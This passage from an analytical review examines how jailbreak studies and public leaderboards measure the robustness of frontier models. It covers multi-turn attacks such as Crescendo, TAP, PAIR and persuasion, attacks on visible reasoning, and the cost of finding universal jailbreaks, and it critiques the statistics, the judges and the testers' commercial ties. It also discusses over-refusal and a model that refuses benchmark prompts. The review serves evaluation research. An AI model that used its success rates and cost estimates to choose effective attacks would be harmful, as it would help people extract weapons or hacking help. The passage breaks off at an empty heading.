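*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Cisco study of eight open models, describes the method in more detail. Cisco drew 1,024 single prompts at random from a proprietary database. For the multi-turn test, it attacked each of 96 fixed goals with five strategies. The 2026 figures fit the same design, with about 466 attacks per model in about 97 conversations. A "conversation" in the later report therefore seems to be a group of about five attacks on one goal, and the single prompts probably had separate goals.

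The categories differ as well. Cisco sorts the single prompts by types of content that include hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, and the multi-turn attacks by categories that include murder, bomb threats and prompt extraction. A model that swears on request but refuses to help with a murder could do badly on single prompts and well in the multi-turn test, even if the number of turns had no effect.

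Amazon's Nova results are the clearest sign that the tests measure different things. An attacker with several turns can always send the single prompt first, so with the same goals, prompts and judge, a competent attacker should do at least as well over several turns as in one. Drops of 26 to 35 points mean that something besides the number of turns changed. Prompt selection may explain the drops, since Cisco chose its single prompts partly for their high success rates, while a multi-turn attacker writes its own messages. Content filters may also explain them. When Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley introduced Cisco's public leaderboard, they noted that some cloud providers apply filters that testers can't turn off, and these might catch more of the multi-turn attacks than of the single prompts. Cisco has not tested either explanation, and it treats the Nova results as evidence that resisting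 single prompts and resisting persistent attackers are separate abilities.

Studies that use the same goals for single-turn and multi-turn attacks have found smaller or less consistent effects. *MultiBreak* still found an advantage for multi-turn attacks, though its selection of successful attacks favoured the multi-turn ones. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) tested older models with both versions of each attack. On average, the single-turn versions succeeded 21.0% of the time and the multi-turn versions 24.1%.

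The difference is small on average but larger for some models. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several turns and 8.3% worked only as a single prompt. Of those on GPT-3.5, none worked only over several turns and a third worked only as a single prompt. Spreading the same attack over several turns can therefore help against one model and hinder it against another, but these matched results don't support a typical effect as large as the gaps in Cisco's table.

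Cisco also offers company priorities as an explanation. According to its summary of the study, models with wide gaps between the two tests tended to come from developers that emphasise capability in public, and models with narrow gaps from developers that emphasise safety. Google's results fit this explanation poorly. Chang and colleagues had linked the narrow gap of Google's small open model Gemma 3 1B (from 15.33% to 25.86%) to the company's attention to safety, but in 2026 its Gemini 3 Pro had the widest gap of all 15 models. A model as small as Gemma 3 1B may also resist some attacks because it can't write a usable answer.

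### How precise the percentages are

Cisco publishes 95% margins of error that treat every attack as independent. For GPT-5.4, with about 466 attacks, the margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.2468 \times 0.7532}{466}} \approx 0.039,$$

or 3.9 percentage points either way. But if about five attacks pursue each goal, their results are probably related, because a model that guards one goal well may resist all five. In the extreme case, where all the attacks on a goal succeed or fail together, the test contains only about 97 independent results, and the margin grows to 8.6 points.

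Cisco does not make this adjustment. Statisticians usually do so by replacing the number of attacks $n$ with an effective number,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of attacks per goal, here about 4.8, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. If $\rho$ were 0.5, the 466 attacks would be worth about 161 independent ones, and the margin would be 6.7 points. Cisco doesn't publish the correlation, so the true margin for GPT-5.4 could be anywhere between 3.9 and 8.6 points.

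With the wider margins, the eight models between 7.89% and 16.20% could not be reliably ranked against each other, but there would still be a gap between them and both Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast.

The correlation also determines how many goals a persistent attacker could achieve. If successes against GPT-5.4 were independent and equally likely on every goal, at least one attack would succeed on about $1 - 0.7532^{4.8}$, or 74%, of the goals. If the successes were concentrated on as few goals as possible, the figure would be about 25%. For a company worried about persistent attackers, where the true share falls in this range matters more than the published ASR, and Cisco could calculate that share from its records.

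Results for single categories are much less precise. Most combinations of model and category contain five attacks, so the ASR can only be a multiple of 20%. A model with a true rate of 20% would show 0% about a third of the time. Five is the usual number of strategies per goal, which suggests that many categories contain only one goal. If so, the highest category rate, 61.33% for murder, comes from 15 models' responses to a single request, made with five strategies. Cisco warns against reading these results as estimates for individual models and recommends using them to choose subjects for further testing.

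### Labels, selection and commercial interest

Cisco's analysis uses success labels that were already in its dataset. Conley and Chang did not recheck them, and they don't say how many came from people rather than automatic judges. In the earlier study of open models, GPT-3.5 Turbo both wrote the attacks and judged the replies. The 2026 report names neither its attacker nor its judge. If Cisco still used a model that old, the attacker was probably much weaker than the targets, which would have lowered the ASR, and the judge's errors could have raised or lowered it.

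The choice of prompts also affects the results. Cisco says it balanced broad coverage against prompts with high success rates, and included deliberately difficult prompts on violence and self-harm. The ASRs therefore describe performance on this set of prompts. They don't estimate how often ordinary users receive harmful replies, and Cisco doesn't claim they do. The tests also covered models without the extra instructions and filters that a finished product may have.

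Cisco has a commercial interest in the conclusion. In its summary, it argues that if no model is safe against persistent attackers, protection has to come from outside the model, and it mentions its own product, AI Defense. Chang was more cautious in an interview for Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, saying that guardrails reduce the risk but do not eliminate it. The study did not test any added guardrails, so it provides no evidence of how much they would help. Cisco's commercial interest doesn't make the measurements wrong, but an outside group would need the transcripts to check them.

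Zhang and colleagues independently tested four of the models Cisco tested, using different goals and judges, and found the same broad pattern. With both Crescendo and *X-Teaming*, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast were much more vulnerable than Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The large differences between these models are therefore unlikely to come only from Cisco's choice of prompts or labels.

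### Cisco's three recommendations

Cisco recommends that organisations publish the ASR for each of the five strategy families with every model release. This would show weaknesses that an overall rate can hide. But Cisco's own test ran only about 93 attacks per family on each model, so a rate of 25% would have a margin of error of nearly 9 percentage points. Developers would need more goals per family to detect modest changes between releases.

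Cisco also recommends holding a deployment for review if the single-prompt ASR rises by more than 3 points in certain high-risk areas, namely the three types of prompt and the three types of content with the highest ASRs. It chose 3 points because the largest margin of error for any model's overall single-prompt rate was 2.11 points. But the rule compares two measurements, each with its own error, on smaller groups of prompts. Suppose a group has 100 prompts and the true ASR stays at 30%. If the results for the two releases were independent, chance alone would produce a rise of more than 3 points about 30% of the time. Using the same prompts for both releases would reduce false alarms but not necessarily eliminate them.

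The remaining recommendation is to review any model whose single-prompt and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points. Eight of the 15 models meet that condition, including Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn ASR. A model that failed 60% of the time in both tests would not be flagged. A large gap is a reason to investigate, though the two tests probably use different goals. A limit on multi-turn ASR would be a more direct way to find vulnerable models.

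### Reasoning modes

Some models can work through a problem in writing before they answer, and customers can often turn this reasoning mode on or off. When Cisco turned it on for Grok 4.1 Fast, the multi-turn ASR fell from 88.30% to 43.47% and the single-prompt ASR fell from 34.15% to 23.98%. Cisco used the same test program and prompts in both modes. The multi-turn difference is too large to be due to chance, even with only 97 independent results for each mode.

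*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, December 2025) found a similar difference. TEMPEST is an automated attack that runs several conversations with the target in parallel and abandons the less promising ones. Young used it against ten models on the 100 goals in JailbreakBench, a public list, with up to six conversations per goal and five turns in each. The attack succeeded on 97% of the goals against Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and on 42% against Kimi K2 Thinking, which has the same architecture but reasons before it answers.

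Young attributes the whole difference to reasoning because the two models share their architecture, size and training data. But Moonshot released them as separate models, so their later training probably differs too. Cisco's comparison, which changed a setting on one service, comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning.

A more persistent attack might also have achieved more than 42% of the goals against Kimi K2 Thinking. The attacker made an average of 28 calls per goal to that model, compared with 80 to OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, against which it achieved 78% of the goals. TEMPEST drops conversations that score poorly, so a target that refuses firmly at the start could end the search early.

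Judge errors are a less likely explanation for the 55-point drop. DeepSeek V3.1 was both the attacker and the main judge, and Young compared its verdicts with those of Llama Guard 3 on 500 conversations. The two judges agreed on 78.8% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.54 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). DeepSeek counted 74 successes that Llama Guard rejected, and Llama Guard counted 32 that DeepSeek rejected. The net difference is about 8% of the sample, far less than the drop, although the errors may not be evenly spread between the two Kimi models.

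Young acknowledges that earlier evidence on whether reasoning makes models safer is mixed. One study found that reasoning models were consistently safer with reasoning turned off. In another, an attack that interferes with a model's visible reasoning reduced refusals from 98% to below 2%. In a third, reasoning made only a small difference, with an ASR of 34.94% for DeepSeek-R1 and 39.14% for a version without reasoning. In Young's own test, the attacker achieved 96% of the goals against Cogito 2.1, which Young also lists as a reasoning model.

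Young suggests that the results conflict because the studies used different types of attack. Reasoning may help a model detect a misleading story, but it also gives an attacker something new to manipulate. This explanation is plausible, but the studies also used different models and judges. Testing several models with reasoning on and off, against both general attacks and attacks aimed at the reasoning, would separate the two effects.

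Whatever the explanation, Cisco suggests that developers document how reasoning modes and other settings affect safety, alongside the capability results they already publish. Otherwise, a customer who turns off reasoning to save time or money may not know that a published safety result no longer applies.

### Developers' own results

Developers' figures are hard to compare with those from outside testers, but gpt-oss-20b offers a rare chance because OpenAI, Cisco and Young all tested it.

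| Test of gpt-oss-20b | Unit | Failure or success rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's jailbreak evaluation | Replies that were not refusals | 1.8 to 4.0% |
| Chang and colleagues, single prompts | Prompts | 6.35% |
| Chang and colleagues, multi-turn | Attacks | 39.66% |
| Young | Goals | 78% |

Chang and colleagues' single-prompt results are close to the OpenAI figures they cite, but their multi-turn attack success rate is about ten times OpenAI's highest failure rate. They nevertheless describe their results as closely aligned with OpenAI's. A customer who read only OpenAI's evaluation would have had little idea how the model performs against a persistent attacker.

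The two multi-turn results are more compatible than they look, because Chang and colleagues counted each attack separately, whereas Young counted a goal as achieved if any of several conversations succeeded. With five independent attacks per goal and a 39.66% attack success rate, at least one attack would succeed on about 92% of goals. If the successes were concentrated on the same goals, the figure would be about 40%. Young's 78% falls between these figures, although the two studies used different goals, attackers and judges.

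OpenAI's newer results for adaptive multi-turn attackers are closer to Young's measure because OpenAI counts a single unsafe attempt as a failure. Anthropic's published results for adaptive attackers against Claude Opus 5 concern prompt injection, so they do not measure how the model responds when its own user steers a conversation towards a harmful request.

### Claude Opus 4.8 and two versions of Fable 5

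Franco's study of Anthropic's models covers many more goals than Cisco's. The first version of *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, from June 2026, compared Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 on 7,826 goals. Three judges checked each apparent success, and two had to confirm it. A later revision added Fable 5.1 and required four of five newer judges to agree.

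| Attack | Opus 4.8, first version | Opus 4.8, revised | Fable 5, first version | Fable 5, revised | Fable 5.1, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching search (TAP) | 11.51% | 8.52% | 6.10% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Repeated refinement (PAIR) | 7.98% | 7.66% | 4.30% | 4.70% | – |
| One persuasive message | 3.67% | 3.00% | 0.54% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.18% | 0.17% | 0.04% | 0.04% | – |

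The PAIR results cover a different part of the list for each model, so they are not a fair comparison. As originally designed, TAP sends each new version of its message in a fresh session, as PAIR does, so the study provides little evidence about gradual attacks such as Crescendo.

Even in the adaptive attacks, many successes came from the opening attempts. In the TAP test, the first of three rounds, presumably before the attacker had seen any reply, produced 247 of 477 apparent successes against Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1. Franco concludes that further rounds bring diminishing returns. That may be true of this attack, but three rounds are too few to show what a longer search would find, and the success rate in Security Arena was still rising after 15 turns.

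#### What the new judges changed

Replacing the judges reduced the number of confirmed successes from 1,620 to 1,315 for Opus 4.8 and from 702 to 620 for Fable 5. Franco explains that one of the three original judges had confirmed 99 to 100% of the replies it received. A majority therefore needed only one vote from the other two judges.

The effect varied greatly by subject. For TAP attacks on Opus 4.8, confirmed successes fell from 206 to 139 in the child-safety category but stayed at 83 in cybersecurity. For PAIR attacks on Fable 5, confirmed successes rose from 162 to 177 under the apparently stricter rule. The new panel accepted some replies that the old one had rejected, so it was not stricter in every case.

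Both panels saw only replies that an automatic scorer had already flagged during the attack, so Franco treats the rates as lower bounds. Nobody has checked a large sample by hand, but Franco read some of the replies that all five judges had confirmed in the persuasion test of Fable 5.1. About a fifth of these began with a refusal or an educational explanation and then supplied what the attacker wanted, much like the replies that misled the model judges in Gao's test.

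#### The ranking of the three models

Franco ran only two attacks, TAP and the persuasion attack, in full against all three models. Their combined attack success rate is 2.72% for Fable 5, 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1. The revision also shows how the results change with the number of votes needed for a success.

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
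| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest ASR under every rule, but Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 swap places when the requirement rises from two votes to three. This swap shows that using the same panel for every model doesn't reliably preserve the differences between them, contrary to Franco's argument. The "all 5" row also depends heavily on Gemini 3.8 Flash, which confirmed far fewer replies than the other four judges.

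The largest difference is in the persuasion attack, which sends one message and doesn't adapt. Its attack success rate was 0.42% on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. Among prompts that the models answered, the rates were 0.69% and 9.50%, so missing replies don't explain the gap. Franco calls the gap a real loss of robustness between the two versions.

Part of the gap could still come from the newer attacker model that Franco used against Fable 5.1. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success rates about equally for both attacks and should not have made any category safer, but TAP's success rate on child-safety goals fell from 10.17% on Fable 5 to 5.49% on Fable 5.1. These points suggest that the newer attacker is not the only cause. However, an attacker that writes better messages might help a one-message attack more than a search, because a search can recover from a poor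 first message. Franco considers the direction of the change better established than its size, and notes that retesting Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the question.

#### Which model answered

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to Opus 4.8, which writes the reply. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a report by the education company DeepLearning.AI, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. An attack on Fable 5 could therefore end with a harmful reply from Opus 4.8, the other model in the comparison.

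Franco's results don't suggest that this happened often in cybersecurity, one of the areas Anthropic named as a concern. TAP succeeded on 11.4% of cybersecurity goals against Opus 4.8 but only 0.6% against Fable 5. If Opus 4.8 had answered most of the cybersecurity requests sent to Fable 5, the two rates should have been closer. Blocked requests or refusals by Fable 5 itself would better explain the gap.

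Fable 5 returned a reply to only 56.1% of the attempts with TAP and persuasion, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Franco interprets the missing replies as the model declining to engage, but blocking by a separate filter could also explain them. The distinction may not matter to someone choosing a service, as long as the same filter protects the version they buy. But a researcher who wants to know whether Anthropic's training made the model itself more robust would need a record of which safeguard acted and which model wrote each reply.

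## Public leaderboards of commercial safeguards

Leaderboards are meant to stay current by adding new models as they appear, whereas a one-off comparison goes out of date when developers replace the models in it. Cisco runs one, which Sambamoorthy and colleagues introduced, and three more opened in the second half of 2026. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a single attack attempt succeeds. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), published through the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker must spend to find an attack that works reliably. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones.

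### The chance of a break in one attempt

Gray Swan opened its tracker on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. Two of them test safeguards against helping with chemical and biological weapons, using single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 54 models. The score is the chance of a break, meaning a successful jailbreak, within one attempt. Among the newest models, from November 2026, the scores were:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
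|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

In chemistry, attacks succeeded about four times as often on Gemini 4 Neon as on GPT-6.2 Astra, and in biology about twice as often. Small gaps, such as the one between the two OpenAI models in biology, may mean little. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, notes wide confidence intervals in another of the tracker's tests, which measures cheating by agents. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% on that test, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%.

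According to Faisal, Gray Swan found that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. The published scores don't show by how much, because they measure only one attempt per goal. With 15 independent attempts per goal, attackers could achieve anywhere from 2.9% of the biological goals against GPT-6.2 Astra, if the same goals always succeeded, to 36%, if all goals were equally difficult. For Gemini 4 Neon, the range is 6.2% to 62%. The ranges overlap, so GPT-6.2 Astra, which does better against one attempt, might not do better against 15.

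Scores also depend on what counts as an "attempt". Gray Swan gets its attacks from the Arena, a series of public competitions in which people try to jailbreak anonymised models. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prize money for the latest version. The Arena's statistics count each user message as an attempt. If the misuse benchmarks do the same, their scores are rates per message and will look low compared with rates per rollout.

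Because the tracker uses people's attacks, it can include ones that an automated attacker might not invent. But if the benchmarks replay those attacks unchanged, they have the same weakness as other tests that use recorded conversations.

### The search for universal jailbreaks

Timm and colleagues looked for reusable attacks. They assembled 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums, which can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. They drew 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. An attack counts as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

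Each domain has 72 requests. Half ask for specific technical information that would be harmful whatever the stated purpose, and two outside experts reviewed each of these. The other half state a harmful purpose more openly. To save money, Timm and colleagues first tried every attack on eight requests per domain. Attacks that worked on at least four moved on to 24 other requests, and those that worked on at least half of these moved on to all 72. An attack with a 75% success rate would pass the first stage about 97% of the time, so this shortcut should miss few universal jailbreaks.

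| Model | Found among 1,000 random attacks | Found among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost per jailbreak found by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | – |

None of these attacks adapts to the target. Some send a second message after the first reply, but its wording is fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left adaptive attacks for a later version because of their cost, and acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The test therefore omits the attacks that might be most likely to succeed against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

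### How FAR.AI calculates the cost

The average cost is the amount spent on testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The total spent therefore works out to about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 (63 jailbreaks at $58 each) and about $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (18 at $278 each).

This average counts near-copies as separate discoveries, and an attacker may need only one jailbreak. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the expected spending of an attacker who tries attacks in random order and stops at the first reliable one. The attacker tests each attack on $K_1 = 8$ requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and otherwise continues to a total of $K = 103$. That number is large enough to distinguish an 85% success rate from a 75% one with 80% probability. The expected cost is

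$$\bar{c} \times \left[K_1 + \bar{s}\,(K-K_1)\right] \times \frac{V}{W} \times R.$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the average price of one query and $\bar{s}$ is the share of attacks that pass the first test. $V$ is the number of attacks in the pool, and $W$ is the number expected to pass both tests. $R$ corrects for successful attacks that use the same building blocks. It is 1 if all of them are different and 10 if ten successful attacks are copies of one another, so that the formula counts the copies as one discovery.

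Suppose a query costs 5 cents, 10% of attacks pass the first test, 20 of 1,000 attacks would pass both, and $R$ is 3. Each attack then takes $8 + 0.1 \times 95 = 17.5$ queries on average, or about 88 cents. Without the correction, the attacker would expect to try 50 attacks and spend about $44. The correction raises the expected cost to about $131.

By this measure, finding a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. An attacker who skips the first test and runs every attack on all 103 requests would spend $719 to $954 on Grok and about $1,900 to $6,200 on Gemini. Grok was cheaper to break than Gemini under every setting Timm and colleagues tried.

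FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports that Grok and Gemini "each broke for under $300". That is true of the average cost, but the expected cost for Gemini is above $300 in every domain. The choice of measure also changes which domain looks weakest. For Grok, cyber has the lowest average cost, at $24, but the highest expected cost of the four domains with a known jailbreak, at $206. This could happen if many of the cyber jailbreaks were near-copies, which would lower the average cost but have little effect on the expected cost.

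The launch post also gives $58 as the price of an attack that obtained harmful information in every domain, but in the technical report, $58 is the average price of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. None of the random or expert-built attacks was a universal jailbreak in biology for Grok 4.5.

The formula includes only the price of queries, not the attacker's time, the work of building the toolkit, or any accounts that the provider closes. But a skilled attacker would need far fewer tries. Among the expert-built attacks, 77% were universal for Grok in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. Timm and colleagues treat the dollar figures as a way to compare models, since an attacker without their tools would face different costs.

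### What it means for a model to hold

FAR.AI describes Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as having held, because none of the 1,500 attacks was universal in any domain. An attack that worked on half the requests would not have counted as universal, although a person with one harmful goal needs only one answer. A model that held can therefore still give some harmful replies. In Franco's tests, for example, an adaptive search succeeded on about 5% of goals against Fable 5.

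For these two models, FAR.AI gives a minimum cost of about $14,200. With no jailbreak found, $W$ would be zero and the formula would give an infinite cost, so Timm and colleagues set $W$ to $-\ln(0.05)$, or about 3. This is a standard 95% upper confidence limit on the expected number of successes when a test has found none. Every model and domain without a jailbreak gets the same $14,200, including biology for Grok and Gemini, so the figure can't show which of two resistant models is stronger.

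Timm and colleagues interpret the figure as 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least that much. Strictly, it is a lower limit on average spending. If three in 1,000 attacks worked, an attacker who had spent half the average would have about a 39% chance of having succeeded. The limit also applies only to attackers who search the same collection of attacks in the same way.

The judge's errors make the 75% threshold stricter than it looks. GPT-5.4-mini scored each reply for compliance, relevance and harmful content, and counted an attack as a success only if the reply passed all three tests. Compared with human labels on 600 replies, it wrongly accepted 2.3% of failures and missed 23.6% of successes. At those rates, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%.

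In biology, the judge missed 33% of successes, so even an attack that always worked would score only 67% on average. This may partly explain why random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. It can't be the whole explanation, because ten of the expert-built attacks passed the threshold in biology against the older Grok 4.3. The best attacks may produce more complete replies, which the judge would be less likely to miss.

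The judge's misses are less likely to explain the results of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues found no successful jailbreaks in 200 random replies from two earlier models by the same companies, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. That check did not include the two newer models.

A result from one week in July is also weak evidence about a model's safeguards on other dates. The US government restricted Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after its public release, because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the jailbreak had been dealt with by the time access returned on 1 July. FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later. FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as new models appear, but the July results include no GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models.

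### Over-refusal as a counterweight

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score from FAR.AI and on Gray Swan's two misuse benchmarks, but nobody could use it. The Safety Index addresses this by including harmless requests on the same subjects as the harmful ones. Artificial Analysis combines the share of harmful requests refused, $r$, with the share of harmless requests answered, $h$, in a mean that gives more weight to refusals. If this is an ordinary weighted average, the score is

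$$S = w\,r + (1-w)\,h, \qquad w > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Suppose $w$ is 0.6. A model that refuses everything scores 60%, even though it answers no harmless requests. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones scores 87.4%, the same as a model that refuses 85% and answers 91%. The first of these two would frustrate many legitimate users, while the second would answer 15 times as many harmful requests. Anyone choosing between them needs to see both rates as well as the combined score.

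*Libra-Leaderboard* (2025) combines safety with general performance and scores a model by its distance from the ideal result. In the simplest version of this idea, a model with 100% for safety and 60% for performance is 0.40 from the ideal, while one with 80% for both is 0.28 away and ranks higher, although both average 80%. However, general performance is not the same as willingness to answer harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

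Refusals that prevent misuse may also block useful work, and the balance is hardest to judge where the same knowledge serves both purposes. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* points out that the knowledge that lets models help develop disease therapies could also contribute to biological misuse. Sehwag (2026) makes a similar point in *Introducing DualChem*, about a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI built with a US government centre.

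The first version of the Safety Index avoids much of this difficulty by covering only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, self-harm and child abuse. It leaves out subjects such as bias and manipulation, where the right reply is a matter of judgement. That makes its verdicts easier to defend, but it probably misses the hardest cases of over-refusal.

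The index combines four public tests with AA-Safety-Adversarial, which Artificial Analysis developed to check whether models still refuse requests under common adversarial techniques. Scoring is based on whether a model refuses or answers each request. The published summary doesn't mention conversations or an attacker that adapts to replies, so it gives no basis for treating the index as a measure of resistance to multi-turn attacks. Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated techniques.

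The index distinguishes refusals by the model from blocks by the developer's interface. This matters to a company that gets the same model through another provider, because that provider may not include the interface's filters. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' interfaces but runs open models locally without any filters, since a motivated attacker could do the same. An open model's score is therefore a poor guide to the safety of a product that runs the model behind well-designed filters.

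### The three leaderboards compared

| | Frontier Hazard Tracker | AI Security Leaderboard | Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Chance of a break within one attempt | Dollars per universal jailbreak | Weighted mean of harmful requests refused and harmless requests answered |
| Attacker | Single-turn and multi-turn attacks, drawn from competitions | Attacks written in advance, some with a fixed follow-up | Common adversarial techniques in one of five tests |
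| Budget | One attempt | 1,500 attacks per model, tested in stages | A set of requests; attempts per request not stated in the summary |
| Layers tested | Not stated with the scores | Model and any provider filters, through the developer interface | The same for closed models; open models without filters |
| Harms | Chemical and biological misuse; other benchmarks cover other subjects | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, cyber | Weapons, offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety |
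| Over-refusal | Not part of the misuse scores | Not tested | Part of the score |
| Test items | Private | Partly redacted; full report on request | Four public tests and one of its own |
| Funding and ties | Gray Swan pays, and sells private tests to developers | Nonprofit that has worked with OpenAI | Risk categories developed with Nvidia and Microsoft |

All three organisations have ties to companies whose models they may test. Faisal reports that Gray Swan has a written conflict-of-interest policy and pays for its public tests itself, but also sells private evaluations to developers and is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks. The tracker includes one of Nvidia's models. FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* announces more than $30 million in new funding and describes the organisation's work with OpenAI to improve GPT-5's safeguards. The Future of Life Institute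 (2025) lists Gray Swan's Arena and FAR.AI among the outside groups that tested one developer's models before release.

A company that depends on developers for business or access has a reason to avoid offending them, and outsiders can't easily tell whether this affects decisions such as which attacks to include. But these ties don't show that any score is wrong. Testers often need a developer's cooperation to get early access, and FAR.AI's work with OpenAI led to fixes. The leaderboards aren't fully independent of one another, since Gray Swan and Cisco both supported the work on risk categories for the Safety Index.

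### Where the rankings agree

Gray Swan's newest scores cover later models than FAR.AI's July results, so the two leaderboards can be compared only by company. On both, OpenAI's models resisted misuse better than Google's. In August, a monthly ranking by the security vendor F5 (2026) placed Claude Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last, which agrees with FAR.AI's results for those two models. The earlier tests by Cisco and by Zhang and colleagues found the same broad division, with older Gemini and Grok models more vulnerable than Anthropic's.

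The leaderboards differ on which subject is better protected. In FAR.AI's test, biology was the hardest domain to break. On Gray Swan's tracker, biological attacks succeeded more often than chemical ones against all three of the new models above. The two leaderboards tested different models with different requests, but their different units of measurement could also produce this pattern. A safeguard that makes replies on biology unpredictable could keep every attack below 75% and still allow occasional breaks. FAR.AI's judge also missed a high share of the successful attacks in biology, which could have contributed.

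Company rankings can also reverse when the type of attack changes. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's test of resistance to hidden instructions (indirect prompt injection). *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, attributes the largest differences in robustness to companies' investment in particular safeguards, and only modest differences to general capability. A company with a strong biology filter will therefore do well in a biology test, but not necessarily in others.

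Two accurate leaderboards could also disagree because they tested a service in different weeks. SecureBio found that models' scores on BioTIER, its test of refusals in biology, changed from one day to the next, and interprets this as evidence that providers keep modifying their safeguards.

Even with exact measurements, the Safety Index could rank models differently from Gray Swan and FAR.AI. A cautious model that refuses many harmless questions could score very well with those two but only moderately on the index. Fable 5 might be such a model, since DeepLearning.AI reported that it refused some questions in independent benchmarks.

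### Private test items

Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data. Secrecy is also useful in tests of weapons knowledge, because a published list of successful attacks could help people misuse the models.

The provider of a commercial model still receives the test items when its model is tested. A company that sells private evaluations may also show a developer attacks similar to those in its public benchmark, unless it keeps the two sets separate.

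Gray Swan publishes its results for each model for free, so anyone can compare the scores. But the requests and replies are private, so outsiders can't verify that the requests are harmful, that the judge recognised the successful attacks, or that the attacks don't happen to suit one company's models. These checks matter in practice because studies of judges have found errors large enough to change a ranking.

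Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page shows what public items make possible. XSTest is an over-refusal test that pairs harmless prompts that only sound dangerous with similar prompts that really are unsafe. The lab has released the results of 81 models on each of the 450 prompts, and has fitted a simple statistical model to them,

$$p = \sigma(\theta - z),$$

where $p$ is the chance that a model handles a prompt correctly, $\theta$ measures the model's overall ability and $z$ the prompt's difficulty. The function $\sigma$ converts the difference into a probability. Researchers can use such a fit to find prompts that otherwise good models get wrong and poor ones get right, which may be a sign of a faulty prompt or label. But the lab also marks XSTest as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models. Training on the public prompts could be one reason, and real improvement another.

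Some testers look for a compromise between openness and secrecy. *Libra-Leaderboard* uses rolling updates so that prompts that have leaked into training data lose influence over time. Timm and colleagues publish their method, their error rates and a redacted report, and offer the full version to governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers. This allows more scrutiny than complete secrecy, but it also gives developers details of attacks that FAR.AI may use to test their next models. FAR.AI held some attacks back, which could help show whether a developer has fixed a general weakness or only the examples it has seen.

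## Tests carried out by people

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, covertly tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help plan an attack in the United States, and got the help they sought from all four. The investigators ran the tests by hand, using the products the public uses. Most benchmarks instead use programs as attackers, which may lack skill or drift from the goal, and which usually reach a model through its developer interface.

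### GAO's covert tests

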